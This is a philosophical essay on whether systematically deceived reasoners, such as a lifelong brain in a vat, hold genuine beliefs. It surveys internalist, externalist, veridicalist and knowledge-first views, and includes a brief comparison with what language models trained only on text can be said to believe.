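# Whether systematically deceived reasoners still hold genuine beliefs

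## The deceived reasoner and the four questions asked about her

Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have used imaginary victims of large-scale deception to test ideas about knowledge. The victim reasons as well as anyone else, but her evidence about some large part of the world misleads her in an orderly way, and she cannot tell. Such a situation is a *systematic deception*. It does not require a deceiver, since an accident could produce the same misleading evidence.

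Most of the literature is about whether a systematically deceived reasoner could know anything about the world around her. Philosophers disagree just as much about the prior questions of what she believes and whether her state counts as belief.

### The demon, the vat and the staged town

René Descartes (1641), in *Meditations on First Philosophy*, builds up to the most famous case in steps. His senses sometimes mislead him about small or distant things, but that gives him little reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. Dreams do give him a reason, because he has dreamt that he was dressed and sitting there while he lay undressed in bed, and he can find no certain mark that separates waking from sleep. Two and three make five whether he is awake or dreaming, but an all-powerful God could make him go wrong even about arithmetic. Descartes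 does not want to accuse God of this, so he imagines a malignant demon that has used all its skill to deceive him. He supposes that the sky, the earth, colours and sounds are illusions. He also resolves to think of himself as having no hands, eyes, flesh or blood, and "as falsely believing that I am possessed of these".

Descartes thus describes the demon's victim as having false beliefs, but he does not argue for this description. A few paragraphs earlier, he comes close to raising a problem for it when he compares dream images to paintings. A painter who invents a satyr combines parts of real animals, and even a wholly new creature must be painted in real colours. If thoughts are formed in the same way, a mind that has had no contact with hands might be unable to form the thought of a hand. Descartes still lets the victim have such thoughts, even though the demon scenario removes every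 physical thing they could be modelled on.

The modern version replaces the demon with a computer. A brain floats in a vat of nutrients, and the computer sends its nerves the signals that a normal life would have sent. Gilbert Harman formulated this version in 1973 and Hilary Putnam popularised it in 1981, according to Rebus Community's *Skepticism*. Gary Ebbs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* (2025), suggests that philosophers came to prefer the vat because the demon's powers are mysterious and unexplained. *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, the entry that his replaced, gives another reason. Materialists, who take the mind to be a physical system, cannot accept a story in which minds exist and matter does not, but they have to take a brain in a vat seriously because it is matter.

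The staged world needs no exotic technology. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank, who is twenty-nine when the film begins, has grown up in Sea Haven, an island town that is actually a huge television studio. His mother, wife and best friend are actors, and about 5,000 hidden cameras broadcast his life. He is too afraid of water to leave because of an accident the producers staged in his childhood. In a 2001 article also titled *The Truman Show*, McGuire compares the show's director with Descartes' demon and treats Truman as radically mistaken about his world.

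Truman, however, is wrong about much less than the demon's victim. As Philosophy Talk's *Is It Real or Is It Simulated?* puts it, the objects in a case like his are real and only the people are pretending. A sceptical hypothesis is a story that fits all our experience but would, if true, undermine what we think we know. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers distinguishes global sceptical hypotheses, which threaten every claim about the external world, from local ones, which threaten only a few. An example of a local hypothesis is that the zebra at the zoo is a mule with painted stripes. The demon and the lifelong vat are global hypotheses, and Sea Haven falls somewhere between global and local.

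Most people would readily say that Truman, in *The Truman Show*, wrongly believes that his best friend is really his friend. So a person can have beliefs even if he has been deceived from birth by people who control nearly all his evidence. If a brain in a vat has no beliefs, the reason must be something peculiar to the vat rather than the scale of the error.

### Ada and Ben

Two invented people make the point easier to follow. Ada is *envatted*, which is to say that she is a brain in a vat, and she has been one from birth. Her case follows the strict conditions that Putnam set. The machinery came into being by chance, with no designer, and her world contains nothing except her brain, the vat and the machines. It has no trees in it, and nobody who has ever seen one. This morning the computer gives her the experience of walking through a park, and she says, "There is a tree in front of me."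 (Ada has no mouth. Her brain sends out the signals that would normally move one, and the computer returns the sound of her voice. "Says" is short for this.)

Ben lived an ordinary life among ordinary trees until last night, when someone moved his brain to a vat while he slept. This morning he has the same experience as Ada and says the same words.

Ben is the easy case because his words keep their old meanings, at least for a while, as Ebbs notes of people in his position. Ben therefore falsely believes that there is a tree in front of him. He is still right about much else. According to the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of a person's claims to knowledge survive a recent move to a vat, such as where he was born or that he owns a black cat.

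Ada has no such earlier truths to rely on. But if the computer had fed her a copy of Ben's life, their brains could now be identical cell for cell, and the only difference would be where their past signals came from. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference can affect what Ada and Ben believe.

### The sceptical argument

Sceptics about the external world use cases like Ada's in a short argument. Let P be something you take yourself to know, for example that there is a tree in front of you.

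1. If you know that P, then you know that you are not envatted.
2. You do not know that you are not envatted.
3. So you do not know that P.

The first line relies on a principle that philosophers call closure: someone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, knows the other as well. If there is a tree in front of you, you are not in Ada's world, because her world has no trees. The second line relies on the fact that your experience would be just the same if you were envatted, so you cannot tell from experience which situation you are in. The same argument applies to tables, hands and other people. Avnur (2023), in *Veridicalism and Scepticism*, says this form of argument has been a mainstay of the field since at least Barry Stroud's work of 1984. He explains that the conclusion disturbs people because someone who does not even know that there are tables may, for all she can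 tell, be completely wrong about the world and her place in it.

Philosophers who resist the conclusion usually try to show that one of the first two lines is false. But the argument also depends on assumptions that appear in neither line, including one about objects. Avnur observes in a later book, *The Skeptic and the Veridicalist*, that the sceptic takes tables to be things that could not exist in a simulation or in a demon's mind, and a philosopher with a different theory of tables could refuse to grant this.

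The assumption that matters more for Ada is about belief. Ebbs states that any sceptical hypothesis of this kind must be compatible with your believing that P. It is compatible only if your belief would have the same content whether or not the hypothesis were true. The sceptic asks you to imagine yourself in Ada's place, thinking what you think now and being wrong. If Ada cannot think what you think, then nobody in her position is wrong in the way the sceptic had in mind. Putnam's argument that we are not brains in vats starts from the idea that someone in her position cannot think what you think.

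### Four questions about one sentence

When Ada says that there is a tree in front of her, we can ask whether her belief is true, whether it is justified, what its content is (what it says about the world), and whether it is a belief at all. People often confuse these questions, although everyday cases show that answering one need not settle the others. Suppose a traveller reads a timetable that a prankster has altered and expects her train at nine. Her belief is false, but most people would call it justified, since travellers have good reason to trust timetables. Its content is clear, and her running for the platform shows that she holds it. A second traveller who picked the right time by tossing a coin would have a true but unjustified belief.

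The questions are harder to answer for Ada, partly because some depend on others. Whether her sentence is true depends on what would make it true. If her word "tree" refers to trees, the sentence is false, but if it refers to the part of the program that produces her tree experiences, the sentence may well be true, since that part is running. Whether she is justified is a more independent question, and answering it doesn't settle what she is thinking about. As far as Ada can tell, she has the same reasons for expecting a tree as any walker in a real park. Epistemologists who judge justification from the reasoner's own point of view will count her as justified, while those who require a method that reliably leads to truth have grounds to disagree.

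People can genuinely believe things that are false, as the traveller shows for a single belief and Truman for half a lifetime of them. So Ada may really believe what she thinks even if almost all of it is false. Her sincerity doesn't settle what she believes, because it shows at most that she means what she says, and what she says is in dispute.

### Belief, content, avowal and disposition

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. This definition includes many beliefs that never come to mind. A woman who put milk in the fridge this morning believes all day that it is there, even if she doesn't think of it until she wants tea. Hoping that there is milk in the fridge, or supposing it for the sake of argument, is a different attitude towards the same thing.

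That "same thing" is the belief's *content*, the way it represents the world, which determines when the belief is true. Words don't reliably identify content, because different sentences can express the same content. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express one proposition in two languages. The same sentence can also express different contents. When two friends in different cities tell each other on the phone, "It's raining here", one can be right and the other wrong, because each is talking about their own city.

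Ada and Ben also share their words, and philosophers disagree over whether they are like the two friends. *Content internalism* is the view that two thinkers who are alike on the inside have beliefs with the same contents. "Inside" here covers whatever one can describe about a brain and body without mentioning anything beyond the skin or assuming what the thoughts are about. *Content externalists* deny this view and hold that content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and causal history. If Ada's brain matches Ben's, an internalist must say they have the same belief about the tree, while an externalist can say their beliefs differ.

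A *sincere avowal* is a first-person statement of what one believes, made without intent to mislead. For example, a man whose wife asks about the stove says, "I believe I turned it off", and means it. *Belief-like dispositions* are tendencies to act, infer, feel surprise and plan as one would if the proposition were true. The woman with the milk walks past the shop without buying any, offers a guest white coffee, and is puzzled when she opens the fridge if her son has finished the bottle.

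Avowal and dispositions usually agree, so nobody needs to ask which of them constitutes the belief. But they can conflict, as they would if the man at the dinner party fidgeted through dessert and drove home early to check the stove. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that when people sincerely assert one thing but are disposed to act quite otherwise, it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't.

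Ada's avowal is as sincere as Ben's, but her dispositions are harder to describe. As she experiences it, she would step around the tree and be startled if her hand passed through the bark. An onlooker beside the vat would find only signals passing between a brain and a machine.

### Four answers, and a case outside the thought experiments

On Descartes' picture, Ada and Ben both believe that there is a tree in front of them, and both are wrong. Other philosophers hold that Ada has a different belief, about something in the machinery that feeds her, and that this belief is true. Others deny that she has any belief about an outside world, because nothing connects her words with one. On the fourth view, what she believes depends on her dispositions, so she believes there is a tree to the extent that she is ready to act, infer, plan and feel surprise as she would if there were one.

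The dispositional answer does not strictly compete with the others. Someone who accepts it can agree that Ada has some belief, but must still say whether her dispositions fit the proposition that there is a tree or a proposition about the state of a computer.

The same questions arise for language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text. A model that has learned only from text has never perceived a tree, but it can still write that oaks lose their leaves in winter. We can check whether that sentence is true, but it is much less clear whether the model's word "oaks" refers to oaks, or whether the model believes anything about them.

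The comparison with Ada is imperfect. People who had seen trees wrote much of the model's training text, so its words have an indirect link to trees that Ada's lack, since nobody in her world has seen one. Ada is also sincere by stipulation, whereas a model that has learned to speak as an assistant may produce "I believe" because assistants talk that way, so its sincerity needs separate evidence. Researchers can train a model on documents that describe invented facts. That model is closer to Truman than to Ada, because much of what it has learned is sound and someone has staged the rest.

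## The same beliefs, mostly false

Descartes says that the demon's victim falsely believes he has hands, and it is natural to describe Ada the same way, as believing what we believe and being wrong about nearly all of it. Chalmers sets out this standard view in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) before rejecting it. On this view, a brain in a vat believes that it has a body and is walking in the sunlight, when it has no body and is in a dark laboratory. It may think it is in Tucson when it is in Australia.

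In the First Meditation, Descartes imagines that the physical world doesn't exist while his thoughts stay the same. This works only if his belief about his hands has the same content whether or not the hands exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, the reasoning seems to assume that no change in our surroundings, however radical, could alter what we believe as long as we stayed the same inside.

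Philosophers call content *narrow* if any exact duplicate of the thinker must share it, and *broad* (or *wide*) if it depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. An exact copy of a penny must have the same shape as the original, but it need not be in anyone's pocket. Narrow content is like the penny's shape, and broad content is like its being in a pocket.

The internalist's account of Ada is at least simple. If her brain matches Ben's, they draw the same conclusions from the same experiences, and neither could discover any difference by reflection. The same description then fits both minds, and Ben's childhood among real trees is a fact about his surroundings. An externalist will reply that this description leaves out something real. Internalists have therefore also argued from the nature of experience, the explanation of behaviour and our judgements about who is justified.

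### Inner duplicates

Horgan and Tienson (2002) call two creatures *phenomenal duplicates* if their experiences feel exactly the same throughout their lives. They ask the reader to imagine such a duplicate and assume nothing else about it, so it might be a brain in a vat. Suppose Ada's life has felt just like Ben's, and Ben, while he still had a body, once saw a picture that seemed to hang crooked. The argument then runs as follows.

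1. Ben's experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of him and it hangs crooked. This condition comes with what the experience is like. Ada's experience is like his in every way, so it has the same condition.
2. Ada accepts what her experience presents, as Ben does. Her acceptance feels like believing rather than wondering, and it seems to her to have the usual causes and effects: she seems to see the picture and then to walk over and straighten it. Such a state is a belief.
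3. What an experience is like depends only on what happens in the brain. The picture affected Ben's experience by affecting his eyes, and his eyes affected it by sending impulses along nerves. If something else had sent the same impulses, he would have had the same experience.
4. So Ada and Ben share a kind of content that depends on nothing outside them.

Horgan and Tienson extend this well beyond perception. Ada can think that there is beer in the fridge, hope that her lateness hasn't angered her husband, and form theories about things too small to see. They hold that these thoughts also have the same content as the matching thoughts of someone living an ordinary life.

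Horgan and Tienson support the claim about accuracy by pointing out that Ada and Ben would check their experiences in the same way. Each might seem to hold a level against the frame and find that an uneven wall had misled them, or that the picture was a hologram. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an externalist who thinks that Ada's word "picture" refers to something in the computer can agree that she would run the same checks and say that she is running them on that thing. Horgan and Tienson themselves treat the shared checks only as evidence of shared content. They rely mainly on introspection, on the conviction that an experience like this one needs a real picture to be accurate.

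Some philosophers do not share that conviction. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that we lack adequate reason to think that what experience is like determines even perceptual belief, and that we have some reason to doubt that it determines the content of other thoughts. Others deny that what an experience is like depends only on the brain.

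Loar defends a more cautious version in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*. Suppose someone shows you a series of indistinguishable lemons, you think "that's yellow" about each, and you then learn that some were hallucinations. It would be natural to say that all your thoughts presented their objects in the same way. Each purported to pick out a particular thing, whether or not a lemon was there. Loar calls this feature directedness, and he thinks a brain that had always lived in isolation would have it too.

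Loar nevertheless agrees with externalists that causal and social relations settle what our concepts refer to. He even doubts that an isolated brain could have concepts that pick out spatial relations. We grasp "between" or "curved" partly by attending to examples we see, and seeing is a relation to things outside us. On his view, Ada thinks about the tree the way we do, but it is harder to conclude that what she thinks is false. A belief is false only when the world fails to meet some condition. That condition normally depends on what the belief's concepts refer to, and on Loar's view few of Ada's concepts refer to anything.

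### Explaining what Ada tries to do

This afternoon Ada and Ben each seem to see dark clouds, and each tries to pick up an umbrella. Both fail because neither has an arm, but their brains send out the same signals. We would explain Ben's attempt by saying he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. The same explanation seems to fit Ada's attempt, and it would be odd if identical attempts needed different explanations.

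In 1987, Jerry Fodor turned this thought into an argument for narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in roughly these steps.

1. Beliefs and desires cause our behaviour because of their content.
2. A thing's power to cause effects depends only on what it is like inside, so duplicates have the same powers.
3. Duplicates can differ in the broad content of their beliefs.
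4. So beliefs must also have a narrow content, which duplicates share and which explains what they do.

Ben could have got water by turning a tap in his old kitchen, and Ada cannot. Defenders of the argument reply that this does not show that duplicates differ in their powers, because we should compare powers in the same surroundings. An astronaut who lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon is not thereby stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth.

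Tyler Burge, one of the leading externalists, answered that we often identify a thing's powers by its normal surroundings. Even if a surgeon might replace a heart with an organ that pumps waste in some other creature, it would still be reasonable to put the two organs in different categories. If beliefs are like organs in this respect, Ada's and Ben's beliefs could differ even if they made their brains send out the same signals. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

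Gabriel Segal's argument doesn't rely on a general claim about causal powers. People have reasoned for centuries about ghosts and witches, and chemists once reasoned about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. None of these exists, so nothing in the environment can supply the content of the concepts. Yet a man's belief in ghosts can explain why he won't sleep in a certain house, and the explanation is equally good whether or not ghosts exist. Segal suspects that the same is true of concepts that do refer to a real kind. If so, Ada could have the concept of a tree in the way we have the concept of a ghost.

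The comparison helps her less than it seems to. We can explain what a ghost is supposed to be by mentioning dead people and solid walls, and we have met both. Descartes' painter made up a satyr from the parts of real animals. When Loar sets out the externalist case, he says that a concept may fail to refer, but it must then describe its missing object using other concepts that do refer. Segal's examples show that a concept can survive the absence of its own object, but in Ada's world nearly all the objects are missing at once.

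### The new evil demon

In 1983 Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used Descartes' demon to pose a new problem, which Cohen developed in a 1984 paper. The old problem was how we can know that no demon is deceiving us. The new one, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains, is how we should judge someone who is deceived, assuming that we are not.

Lehrer and Cohen argued against *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to truth.

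1. The demon's victim is no less justified in her beliefs than we are in ours.
2. The processes that produce her beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Cohen defends the claim about the victim by appealing to responsibility. If a person's belief is appropriate to the evidence, "he is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". The victim reasons as carefully as we do, and anyone who calls her irrational should be able to say where her reasoning goes wrong.

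Alvin Goldman, the best-known reliabilist, tried to answer the argument by distinguishing two kinds of justification. The victim's beliefs are weakly justified, meaning that she is blameless although her methods are unreliable, while ours are strongly justified because our methods are reliable. Laurence BonJour objected that this misses the original judgement, which was that she is at least as justified as we are. She also seems more than blameless. Someone brainwashed by a cult may be blameless too, but the demon's victim is responding sensibly to her experience.

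An internalist about content can extend the argument. Nobody can have a justified belief without having a belief, so if Ada is as justified as an ordinary walker in believing that there is a tree in front of her, then she does believe it.

The thought experiment assumes from the start that the victim believes exactly what we believe. Majors and Sawyer, who defended a form of reliabilism in 2005, build on a view of content that rejects this assumption. On that view, a person whom a demon has cut off since birth from the kinds of things we deal with cannot be mentally just like us. Juan Comesaña had already described a case that avoids this difficulty, in which a woman lives normally for thirty years before the demon starts deceiving her. By then she has acquired our concepts, and she seems as justified after the deception begins as before it, although she is now usually wrong.

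Comesaña's case restores the problem for reliabilists, but the woman in it is in Ben's position rather than Ada's. If Ada reasons well and responds properly to her evidence, she must have some beliefs for us to approve of, but they could differ in content from ours and be just as well justified. So the new evil demon problem is evidence against the claim that Ada believes nothing, but it gives little help in deciding whether her beliefs are the same as Ben's.

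### Twin Earth

The best-known reason to doubt that inner duplicates think alike is a story that Putnam published in 1975. It is 1750, and nobody yet knows the chemical structure of water. Oscar lives on Earth. On a distant planet, Twin Earth, everything is the same except that a different substance, XYZ, fills the lakes and falls as rain. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". Twin Oscar is Oscar's exact duplicate. (Human bodies consist largely of water, so he can't quite be. Putnam's other examples, such as one in which beeches and elms change places, avoid the problem.)

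Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, although Oscar has never heard of H2O. Oscar uses the word for the kind of stuff he finds around him, whatever its hidden nature turns out to be. Twin Oscar has only ever seen and drunk XYZ, so his word refers to XYZ. Other philosophers extended the conclusion from words to beliefs. If someone put a glass of XYZ in front of each man and both thought "that is water", Oscar would be wrong and Twin Oscar would be right. Their beliefs must then differ in content, although the two men are the same inside.

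Burge added a social version, in which a patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. This is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints. If he had been the same internally but had grown up in a community that used "arthritis" for rheumatic ailments generally, he would have been thinking of a different condition and might have been right.

These cases are a problem for the internalist's account of Ada, whose history differs from Ben's far more than Twin Oscar's does from Oscar's. A few internalists reject the verdicts. Segal, for example, doubts that Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis. More often, internalists reply that the beliefs differ in one respect but agree in another. Oscar and Twin Oscar both believe, roughly, that the clear, tasteless liquid that fills the lakes around here is wet. This shared narrow content yields a belief about H2O when combined with Earth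 and a belief about XYZ when combined with Twin Earth. The words "around here" work like "here" in the telephone call between friends in different cities.

Some reasons for wanting both kinds of content don't depend on Twin Earth. Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who grows up believing that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of a city he knows only as "London", decides that the city is not pretty, and never realises that the two are the same place. His beliefs contradict each other in broad content, but he has made no mistake in reasoning. To explain why he is rational, we need to describe the city as he thinks of it. Robert Stalnaker accepts this but denies that the description has to be narrow, since how the world seems to Pierre may depend on his surroundings.

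Horgan and Tienson apply the two-part reply to experience with an example about barns. Alfred and Bertrand are looking at different barns, and each says, "That's an old barn." In the wide sense, the truth of Alfred's statement depends on the age of his barn, and the truth of Bertrand's on the age of his. In the narrow sense, both statements have the same truth condition, which is that the speaker is looking at an actual barn, rather than a stage front, and that it is old. The narrow condition comes first because it determines what would count as the object of the thought, and the surroundings then determine whether there is such an object.

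Horgan and Tienson say that a completely deceived duplicate's thoughts about cats have the same narrow truth conditions as ours but no wide ones, since the duplicate has never encountered a cat even indirectly. The same is true of Ada's thought about the tree. When an internalist of this kind calls her belief false, it is because the belief's narrow condition requires a real tree and there isn't one. In the wide sense, her thought refers to nothing, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a thought is false or has no truth value.

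Narrow content is also hard to state. "Liquid" and "lake" may have broad contents, so a description that uses them may not be narrow, and we might have no words for one that is. Fodor treated narrow content as a rule that determines a thought's broad content from the thinker's surroundings. He accepted that we therefore cannot put a thought's narrow content into words, because English words have broad contents. Such a rule is neither true nor false by itself, so it can't be what makes Ada mistaken.

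Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne raised a further problem in a 2018 book. Two duplicates are in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250", but one of them is in room 251. If their thoughts share a narrow content, that content is true for one and false for the other in a single world. A defender of narrow content can reply that it is true or false relative to a thinker and a time. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that the notion of narrow content needs further additions of this sort, and that the result is unlikely to be theoretically useful.

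Even a workable notion of narrow content would not show that Ada is wrong. Chalmers defends narrow content and still holds that someone who has always lived in a vat has mostly true beliefs, because he thinks tables and trees could be made of computation. The traditional verdict on Ada therefore requires both that she shares our content and that, for something to count as a tree under that content, it must have a feature no computer could provide.

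### Belief as an attempt to know

Williamson (2014), in *Knowledge First*, suggests explaining belief in terms of knowledge, whereas the views discussed so far start from belief and ask what must be added to get justification or knowledge. On this view, beliefs are the products of faculties whose function is to produce knowledge. When all goes well, the result is knowledge, and when something goes wrong, it is mere belief. Believing is to knowing as trying is to doing. We understand what it is to try to open a door because we know what it is to open one, and in the same way we understand a deceived person's belief as a case in which these faculties failed to produce knowledge.

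Williamson (2000) argues in *A State of Mind* that knowing is itself a state of mind, which undermines the idea that inner duplicates have the same mental life. If he is right, a walker who knows that there is a tree in front of her differs mentally from Ada, although Ada cannot tell that she lacks the walker's knowledge.

Williamson argues that people often can't tell what state of mind they are in, even with ordinary states such as hope. A man may be convinced that he doesn't care who wins a match until he is disappointed by the result and realizes he had been hoping for a different one. People can also lack knowledge without realizing it. Shortly after Lincoln's assassination, a well-informed citizen who has not heard the news still reasonably believes that Lincoln is President, and reasonably believes that he knows this, but he doesn't know it because it is no longer true.

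Williamson also rejects the judgement behind the new evil demon problem. He holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge. A brain in a vat that believes it has hands is therefore not justified, but it has a good excuse, since for all it knows, it does know that it has hands. Cohen and Comesaña's *Rationality and Truth* defends the traditional view that being rational is different from being right. This dispute matters less to whether Ada believes anything than to the theory of justification, because someone who is merely excused for believing something still believes it.

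Ben fits Williamson's picture well. His faculties used to give him knowledge of trees, and this morning they misfired. Ada is a harder case because her brain came into existence by chance. If faculties get their functions from evolution or design, hers have no function that they could fail to perform.

Williamson's account of content also limits what Ada could be trying to know. He calls the supposed layer of narrow mental states a myth and holds that surroundings constrain the content of most beliefs. King Croesus believed that he was rich in gold, but his duplicate on Twin Earth, who owned heaps of a different metal and had never had contact with gold, did not. Ada has had no more contact with trees than the duplicate had with gold. Williamson can say that she is trying and failing to know something, but his account makes it unlikely that she is trying to know whether there is a tree.

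## Different beliefs, mostly true

If Ada isn't thinking about trees, she may be thinking about something her world does contain, and what she thinks may then be true. *Veridicalism* is Chalmers's name for the view that the victims of a lifelong vat, dream or demon have mostly true beliefs. He traces it to a 1949 article by O. K. Bouwsma. Bouwsma reasoned that if a demon makes flowers out of paper, we can discover the trick, so it is an illusion. But if no amount of looking, touching or smelling could reveal the trick, he argued, only the demon has any use for the word "illusion", and he has deceived nobody. Chalmers accepts the conclusion but not this argument, because we can make perfect sense of an illusion that nobody could discover.

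Three later arguments do not depend on what the victim could discover. Putnam's is about how words come to refer to things, Donald Davidson's is about what interpreting a speaker requires, and Chalmers' is about what trees might turn out to be made of.

### What Ada's word "tree" refers to

An ant crawling across a beach could leave a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. We could see the line as a picture of him, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* points out that few people would claim the ant had represented him. Resemblance alone doesn't make one thing a representation of another.

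Putnam thought the same was true of mental images. Suppose that Mars has no trees, and that a Martian looks at a blob of paint and forms an image exactly like the one you have when you picture a tree. The Martian has never come across a tree or anyone who has seen one. Putnam judges that the Martian's image is not an image of a tree, and that a word associated with it would not refer to trees either.

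Both cases lack a causal connection. Putnam's principle, which philosophers call the *causal constraint*, is that a term refers to a thing only if the two are causally connected in an appropriate way. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, stresses that this is a modest claim. It requires some causal link between elephants and our use of "elephant", but doesn't imply that a causal link is enough for reference, or that reference is nothing more than causation.

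Ada is in the Martian's position. Nobody in her world has had contact with trees, so by the causal constraint her word "tree" does not refer to them. Putnam mentions some things it might refer to instead: the "tree in the image", meaning a part of the succession of experiences she has; the electrical impulses that produce her tree experiences; or the feature of the computer's program that produces those impulses. On any of these readings her sentence "There is a tree in front of me" is true, because she is having the experience, the impulses are arriving and the program is running.

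In an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Anthony Brueckner favours the program feature. The same feature recurs whenever Ada has a tree experience, so it plays roughly the same role in her use of "tree" as trees play in ours. Philosophers often mark such things with an asterisk. A *tree\** is whatever in the machine regularly causes Ada's tree experiences, and her belief, in our terms, is that there is a tree\* in front\* of her.

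The causal constraint gives a reason to deny that Ada's word refers to trees, but no reason to think that it refers to anything else. Putnam said only that her word *might* refer to one of the three candidates. Chalmers objects that many words fail to refer even though they have plenty of causal connections. Real chemical processes caused chemists to talk about phlogiston, yet the word "phlogiston" referred to nothing. Someone who finds Descartes' description of the victim natural could say that Ada's "tree" fails to refer in the same way. To show that her belief is true, a philosopher needs some further reason to think that she is talking about the program feature.

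### Can the argument show that you are not Ada?

Putnam used the causal constraint against the sceptic. He compared "I am a brain in a vat" with "I do not exist", which is false whenever anyone thinks it. When Ada says that she is a brain in a vat, her words "brain" and "vat" refer at best to program features. She is not one program feature inside another, so what she says is false. But this shows only that the sentence is false when Ada says it. Her sentence does not mean what yours means, so its falsity doesn't yet show that you are not in her position.

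A simpler version tries to close the gap. "Envatted" here means envatted as Ada is, from birth and in a world without trees.

1. If I am envatted, my word "tree" does not refer to trees.
2. My word "tree" refers to trees.
3. So I am not envatted.

The obvious objection is that the second premise begs the question. Your word "tree" can refer to trees only if there are some, and you could know that there are some only if you already knew you were not in Ada's treeless world. Brueckner therefore weakened the premise to "if my word 'tree' refers to anything, it refers to trees", which doesn't require any trees to exist, and adjusted the first premise to match.

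A critic can still ask how you know even this much before you know which language you are speaking. Brueckner answers that anyone who understands quotation marks and the word "refers" knows that she can use a word to state its own reference. This is called *disquotation*, and it works in every language, including Ada's. Wright defends it by comparing it to knowing that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" denotes the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. You can likewise know that "snow" refers to snow even if you couldn't say what kind of stuff snow is.

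Michael McKinsey, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this reply doesn't go far enough. You know that the sentence "'Tree' refers to trees" expresses a truth, but until you know which language you speak, you don't know *which* truth it expresses. Ada can say the same sentence and be right, because her "tree" does refer to trees\*. If she completed the argument, she would show only that she is not a brain\* in a vat\*, which is true but does not help her.

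Brueckner was not persuaded by this. He said that if the argument is sound when you go through it, it proves exactly what it appears to prove, even if someone on Alpha Centauri might use the same sentences with other meanings to prove that muons move rapidly.

Bob Hale's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the first premise, that an envatted person's word "tree" does not refer to trees. In Ada's own language, "tree" refers to what she calls trees. Only someone who speaks a different language can use "trees" to say what her word fails to refer to. So anyone who asserts the premise in its intended sense is already assuming that they are not Ada. Brueckner holds that the premise is true even when Ada utters it, but it is then only vacuously true, because its "if" clause supposes that she is a piece of software, which is impossible.

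McKinsey uses the causal constraint differently. The sceptic's argument begins by granting that you know something about brains in vats, for example that nobody with a body is one. To know that, you must have the concept of a brain in a vat. The causal constraint implies that a person in Ada's position couldn't have that concept. You can therefore infer, and so come to know, that you are not in her position, which the sceptic says you cannot know. This doesn't beg the question, since the sceptic supplied the premise that you know something about brains in vats. If the causal constraint is true, the sceptic has to give up either that premise or the claim that you cannot know you are not in Ada's position.

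What Ada believes depends little on whether any of these arguments works. The charge of begging the question concerns what a person can prove about her own situation from the inside. We stipulated that Ada is in a vat, so we need only the first premise to describe her beliefs from outside. If the causal constraint holds, she does not believe that there is a tree in front of her, even if nobody can use that fact to refute a sceptic.

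### How long Ben stays wrong

Suppose Ben goes through the same argument on his first morning in the vat. He learned the word "tree" among trees, so it still refers to them, and the first premise is false of him. He would wrongly conclude from the argument that he is not in a vat. Brueckner calls this objection hard to dispute. Putnam's reasoning does not rule out that someone removed your brain last night and put it in a vat.

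Ben's case also changes with time. Externalists often say that when someone unknowingly moves to new surroundings, his words keep their old reference at first but gradually acquire a new one, as PhilPapers' *externalism and slow switching* explains. In the standard example, a man whom *Deference and Self-Knowledge* calls Smith unknowingly moves from Earth to Twin Earth, the planet where XYZ fills the lakes. After some years, his "water" thoughts are about XYZ.

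If the same thing happens to Ben, his sentence about the tree is false this morning but may be true in twenty years, if "tree" has by then come to refer to the program feature he deals with every day. It is odd that his deception could end this way, without anyone telling him anything and without his noticing a change. An externalist can make it less odd by pointing out that words do gradually change what they refer to. Still, Ben's mistake doesn't end on any particular day, and in the intervening years it may be unclear which belief he has.

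Slow switching also raises the question of whether Ben knows what he thinks. We normally assume that a person can know this without investigating his surroundings. Tyler Burge argued that externalism is compatible with this assumption because some judgements about one's own thoughts are self-verifying. When Ben judges "I am thinking that trees are green", he thinks that trees are green as part of that judgement. "Trees" refers to the same thing in the thought and in the judgement about it, so switching him cannot make the judgement false.

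In 1989, Paul Boghossian replied with a case about memory. Someone tells Smith that he has been moving between Earth and Twin Earth, but not when. Smith can't say whether a thought he had last year was about water or about XYZ.

1. If Smith knew last year what he was thinking, and has forgotten nothing, then he knows now what he was thinking then.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He does not know now what he was thinking then.
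4. So he did not know it last year.

If this is right, Burge's self-verifying judgements are infallible without being knowledge.

A defender of Burge can question the third line, because knowing what you think may not require being able to compare it with what you would have thought in other surroundings. Wright makes the related suggestion that authority about one's own mind is a matter of reliability, meaning that people tend to believe they have a certain belief just when they do. Externalism doesn't threaten this, because any change in surroundings that alters the first belief also alters the belief about it to match. The first line is also open to doubt, since a man whose word has changed its reference may be unable to state his old thought even though he has forgotten nothing in the ordinary sense. Gallegos (2015) says in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*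 that many philosophers have found ways to block the argument.

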